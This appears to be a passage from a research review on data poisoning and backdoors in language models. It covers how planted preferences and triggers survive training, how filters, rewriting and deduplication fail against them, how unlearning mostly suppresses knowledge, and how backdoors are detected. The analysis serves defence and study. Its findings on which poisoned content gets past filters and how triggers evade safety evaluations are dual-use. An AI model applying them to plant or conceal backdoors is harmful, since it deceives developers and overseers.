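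These insertions were also much larger than any of the backdoors, at about 7.5 million documents for each tendency. The result shows that a general preference can survive later training, but it doesn't show that a small insertion can create a lasting one.

### Why size works in opposite directions

Larger models ended up with more of the planted behaviour in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, but with less in Graf and colleagues'. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish a single explanation.

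Later training may weaken a general preference more than a conditional rule such as a backdoor. Fine-tuning data rarely opposes a backdoor directly, but it is more likely to include comparisons and recommendations, which could pull a general preference back towards neutral. This might explain the size effect, but that is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing it when they planted both kinds of behaviour in models of the same sizes and gave them the same post-training. The general preference lasted but one of the conditional behaviours didn't, so the distinction alone doesn't predict what survives.

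A larger model has learned more about well-known companies, and fine-tuning might bring that knowledge back into use, whereas an invented rule has no earlier knowledge to compete with. Experiments support part of this explanation. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, on a model with 20 true and 20 false implanted claims. The probes distinguished most of the false claims from the true ones, but failed on several of the most plausible false claims. Contradicting what a model already knows therefore leaves a detectable difference in its internal activity.

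The evidence doesn't show that this resistance grows with model size. Wang and colleagues implanted highly implausible claims in three Claude models of increasing capability, and belief stayed roughly constant. In a series of models that differed only in size, both of their measures of preference for the false claim over the truth stayed flat or rose with size. Graf and colleagues' larger pretrained models didn't resist the preference either. If competing knowledge matters, it must matter mainly during fine-tuning, and nobody has tested this.

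**The measure.** Counting a prompt as a success if one of 32 attempts succeeds makes a weak behaviour look strong. It doesn't create the trend with size, however, since the rate for single attempts rose even faster, from 0.7 to 50.9 percent. This much is tested. The published rates also show that success was uneven. If every attempt by the 1.7-billion-parameter agents had the same 10.9 percent chance of success, the action would appear at least once on

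$$1-(1-0.109)^{32}\approx 97.5\ \text{percent}$$

of prompts. The actual figure was 51.9 percent, so the successes were concentrated on certain prompts or in certain runs.

A more serious difference is that Graf and colleagues can compare the preference before and after fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' study, the agents' low rates before fine-tuning mostly reflect an unfamiliar format, so the figures don't show what fraction of the planted association was lost during clean training. But comparing only the finished models doesn't reconcile the studies, because the final shifts in Graf and colleagues' table also fall as the models grow.

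About half of the main fine-tuning data for Hu and colleagues' agents consisted of tasks that call for computer commands, which may have made it easier for the planted action to appear. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on general conversation and safety examples. In pretraining, all of Hu and colleagues' models in the main experiment saw the same 100 billion tokens, or about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, while Graf and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter throughout. If small models forget faster, as earlier sections suggest, the long run put Hu and colleagues' smallest model at a particular disadvantage. No experiment has swapped the two training recipes while keeping the planted behaviour the same, so their role is also conjectural.

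One further conjecture would allow both results to be right. A larger model may learn more from any training, including the clean fine-tuning. If $E$ is the size of the planted effect, this could be written as

$$E_{\text{after}}=E_{\text{before}}\,e^{-os}$$

where $s$ is how strongly the model learns from the fine-tuning data and $o$ is how much that data bears on the planted behaviour. If $o$ is close to zero, fine-tuning removes little, and a larger model's better retention of rare material decides the outcome. If $o$ is large, the larger model also unlearns faster. To match Graf and colleagues' table, $os$ would have to be about 0.9 in the smallest model and 2.0 in the largest.

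The simplest version of this idea does not easily explain Zhan and colleagues' results. Their clean examples contained no cue, so $o$ should have been small, yet fine-tuning removed at least 80 percent of the backdoor at every size. The examples came from the same kind of programming work in which the backdoor operated, which suggests that $o$ depends on the whole setting of a behaviour, not just its cue.

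## What reduces or removes unwanted retention

How much of a text a model retains depends on how often it sees the text, how much it learns each time and how much of that learning survives later training. Each factor suggests a countermeasure, and testing whether the countermeasure works also tests the explanation. Deduplication and filtering reduce the number of exposures, while further training on clean text should weaken what the model has learned. Unlearning and editing are applied to the finished model, and recent evidence suggests that they mostly hide what it has stored.

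### Removing duplicates

Deduplication deletes extra copies of texts from a collection before training. If Eichin and colleagues are right, it should work well on recited texts, which need many copies to survive interference, but do little about recollected texts, which have few copies.

The evidence on recited texts is consistent with this. Morris and colleagues found almost no extraction beyond the background rate when a large dataset had no duplicates. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2022 in which deduplication reduced memorisation. Testing the prediction about recollected texts would require training the same model with and without deduplication and counting the recollected texts in each case.

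The simplest kind of deduplication removes only exact copies, so a single changed character is enough for a copy to escape. Looser methods compare the short word sequences in two documents. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences, the overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Deduplication limits the retention of wording much more than the retention of facts, because models learn facts from paraphrases, and a thorough paraphrase may have no overlap with the original. Edited copies can also escape it. Suppose two newspapers print the same 200-word agency report, but one changes every tenth word. Each version contains 196 five-word sequences, of which 100 appear in both. The overlap is 100/292, or 34 percent, so a filter that looks for 80 percent overlap will keep both versions. Deduplication would probably also miss most of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, since each contained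 different nonsense.

Graf and colleagues included a deduplication step in their simulation of how comments on web pages reach training data, but it did not change how many planted comments survived. The step compared whole documents, and a comment of about 40 words is a small part of a page.

### Filtering and rewriting

Graf and colleagues' estimate that 0.13 percent of crawled pages could carry a planted comment into the training data is the product of three probabilities:

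$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{extraction keeps them}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}}\approx 0.0013$$

They found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with planted ones and then extracted the main text, which kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. General rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8 percent of the remaining pages, the language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1 percent of the rest. Together, the three filters passed 5.5 percent of the pages that remained after extraction.

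The result is about one crawled page in 750, still twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 training collection. This estimate is rough because it relies on one developer's filters. It also counts every page with comments as open to outsiders, but in a larger sample at most 23 percent of such pages accepted comments from people without an account.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate (7.2 percent) to pages with planted text, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text and are not really a defence against poison. They do reduce the number of insertions, which helps if the number matters, but an insertion that gets through keeps its full effect.

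Filtering by source would be more selective. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's own text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can write on, and comparing successive snapshots of a page. They did not test these ideas. If Feldman's argument is right, such filters could make the model less accurate on obscure subjects, for which an open forum may be the only source. Removing the forum would also leave fewer documents to compete with any insertion that the filter misses.

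Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what remained of four kinds of planted content.

| Planted content | Documents | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger in a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

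Rewriting preserved the content of the harmful exchanges in 70 percent of documents, but it rarely preserved the trigger. Rewriting should therefore prevent most backdoors with unnatural triggers, but not false beliefs or preferences, although Graf and colleagues did not test this by training models on the rewritten text. If a developer makes several rewritten versions of each page, the training data may even contain a false claim in more varied wording than its author used.

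### Clean data, timing and separate storage

Further training on clean data weakens insertions. Souly and colleagues found this with their backdoor, and Wei and colleagues found it with texts that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining. Developers who know which data is sensitive could therefore place that data early in training. But early placement is not always safest, because the earliest records left the strongest trace in Schwarzschild and colleagues' runs with a falling learning rate.

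Anthropic and collaborators at AE Studio have tested GRAM, a method for choosing in advance where a model stores certain knowledge. It adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one for each category of knowledge that could be misused. Text from a category updates only that category's group, which a developer can later remove. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in a production model.

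### Unlearning: suppressed or removed?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data $D$. Let $\theta'$ be the model after unlearning and $\theta_{-D}$ a model trained without $D$. Removal requires

$$\Pr_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\approx\Pr_{\theta_{-D}}(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x$$

and also that $\theta'$ relearns the data no faster than $\theta_{-D}$ would. Suppression only makes the unwanted answer $y$ unlikely on the prompts that somebody thought to test.

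In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods to make it forget some of them. The standard test compares the resulting model with one that never trained on those authors. Two methods used only the prompt, and they failed this test when they had to cover 20 authors. The other four changed the model's parameters. With two authors to forget, three of these four scored above 0.9 out of 1 on the test, and the fourth scored 0.77.

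For each of the 40 questions about the two authors, a second model then wrote and refined prompts of eight kinds, including role play and sentence completion. An automatic judge found leaked information in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of the responses, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5 percent without unlearning. Multiple-choice prompts recovered the least, at 45 to 70 percent.

These figures probably overstate the recovery. A human annotator agreed with the judge on only seven of ten responses, and in two of the other three the judge counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. The paper's main example is an author named Al-Kuwaiti, whose birthplace the model correctly gave as Kuwait City. A model never trained on text about the author might well give the same answer from the name. Running the same attack on such a model would show how much of the apparent recovery is guesswork,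 as texts from after the cut-off did for extraction.

When Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in seven other languages without special framing, only 2.95 percent of responses leaked. But the test measured leaks by counting words shared with a reference answer. If the references were in English, it would miss a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese, and both languages scored zero.

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model. They retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts, then ask it about others that can't be inferred from them. If unlearning had removed the facts, the model would not recover the others. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), accuracy on the other facts returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning.

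新智元 reports figures from Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some scored close to 25 percent when they had to choose a letter from A to D, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. In a few models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the answers.

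The unlearning methods hid the answers in different ways. In some models, any text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal computation, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. In others, the right answer appeared in the middle layers, but the last layers suppressed it. With two of the methods, cancelling a single direction in the model's activations made the right answer rank first 72–84 percent of the time, up from 32–47 percent. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found a similar shared shift when ordinary fine-tuning hid old facts.

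A likely reason is that unlearning methods mostly penalise the output, and training can satisfy the penalty by suppressing the output without removing the information that produces it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to prevent this by removing the patterns that a fact shares with other text before calculating each update, so that the update changes only what is specific to the fact. They report robust unlearning without damage to general performance. Such claims are hard to compare because, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting.

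### Editing the parameters

Editing makes a small calculated change to a model's parameters instead of training it further. It is a natural way to correct a planted falsehood, but the model may still retain the falsehood afterwards. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, replaced facts in three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters using five editing methods, which succeeded on 85 to 97 percent of the facts. They then trained a short prefix of 16 artificial tokens to bring back the original answers for 1,000 edited facts, and tested it on questions about another 1,000 edited facts. Without changing any parameters, the prefix restored the model's original top prediction for an average of 80 percent of the test facts. A prefix made of ordinary text restored 49 percent.

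The prefix can't have contained the answers to questions it was never trained on, so most of the information must have come from the model. Some of it may be general, however, because a prefix could learn what kind of answer a question calls for. Baser and colleagues found that their method also improved recall in unedited models by 54 percent relative to normal use.

Hakimi and colleagues tried to remove memorised wording from OLMo-7B by adjusting what selected neurons contribute to the output. They used 634 passages that the model reproduces almost exactly. After at most five adjustments per passage, they could still recover 24.5 percent of the passages when they tested 21 outputs for each, and 14.5 percent when they checked only the greedy continuation. With up to twenty adjustments, only 2 percent remained. A rival method, REVS, left 32 percent on OLMo-7B but did better than the new method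 on the three other models they tried.

Each of these edits hardly affected the model's general ability on its own, but Hakimi and colleagues found that keeping all of them in the same model damaged it. The table compares the five-adjustment version with REVS, with results averaged over three orderings of the same 100 passages. The unedited model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.59.

| Passages edited | Rise in perplexity, five adjustments | Change on a common-sense test (points) | Rise in perplexity, REVS |
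|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.30 | −2.2 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 52.88 | −14.8 | 2.10 |

The final rise ranged from 1.5 to 108, depending on the order of the edits. REVS did far less damage but left 26 percent of the 100 passages recoverable, compared with 3.7 percent. This is what one would expect if neurons serve many purposes at once. Even after separate edits, the five-adjustment version spoiled 19 percent of correct predictions in other contexts that needed the same words.

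Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation by zeroing one parameter in 50,000, which suggests that more precise edits may be possible, although they tested far fewer texts. Hakimi and colleagues state that their own results show less reproduction under the conditions they tested, but do not show that the underlying information was removed.

### Finding a backdoor in a trained model

Developers can only unlearn or edit what they know about, and ordinary capability tests do not reveal a backdoor. If a fraction $q$ of test prompts contains the trigger, and the planted behaviour then appears with probability $a$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ prompts is

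$$1-(1-qa)^n$$

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and always works, 10,000 test prompts have a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Even then, one strange answer would barely change the average score. A trigger may also look ordinary, such as the current year in the model's instructions. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that this is how models like those in *Sleeper Agents* can pass standard safety evaluations.

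Poisoning sometimes leaves broader signs. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, reports that some of its models scored very differently on truthfulness tests or became easy to prompt into giving harmful answers. Someone without a clean version of the model for comparison may not recognise these scores as abnormal.

Other methods look for the backdoor itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 percent. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

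When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models. According to the same paper, the scanner looks mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked strings similar to the trigger first, but none of them activated the backdoor.

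Searching for a backdoor's trigger has mixed results. In the ToxScreen tests, one method ranked a list of candidate strings by how often each produced the planted behaviour, and it identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three other methods, which built strings from the model's gradients, never found the trigger and instead produced strings that bypass safety training in general.

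A backdoor is easier to detect at the moment it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers of a model's internal activity that distinguished prompts about to cause misbehaviour from other prompts with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They worked even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might have no effect, but switching off certain other features did suppress it.

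Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites targeted latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activity to push it towards bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. In the models tested, this improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers the defenders did not know.
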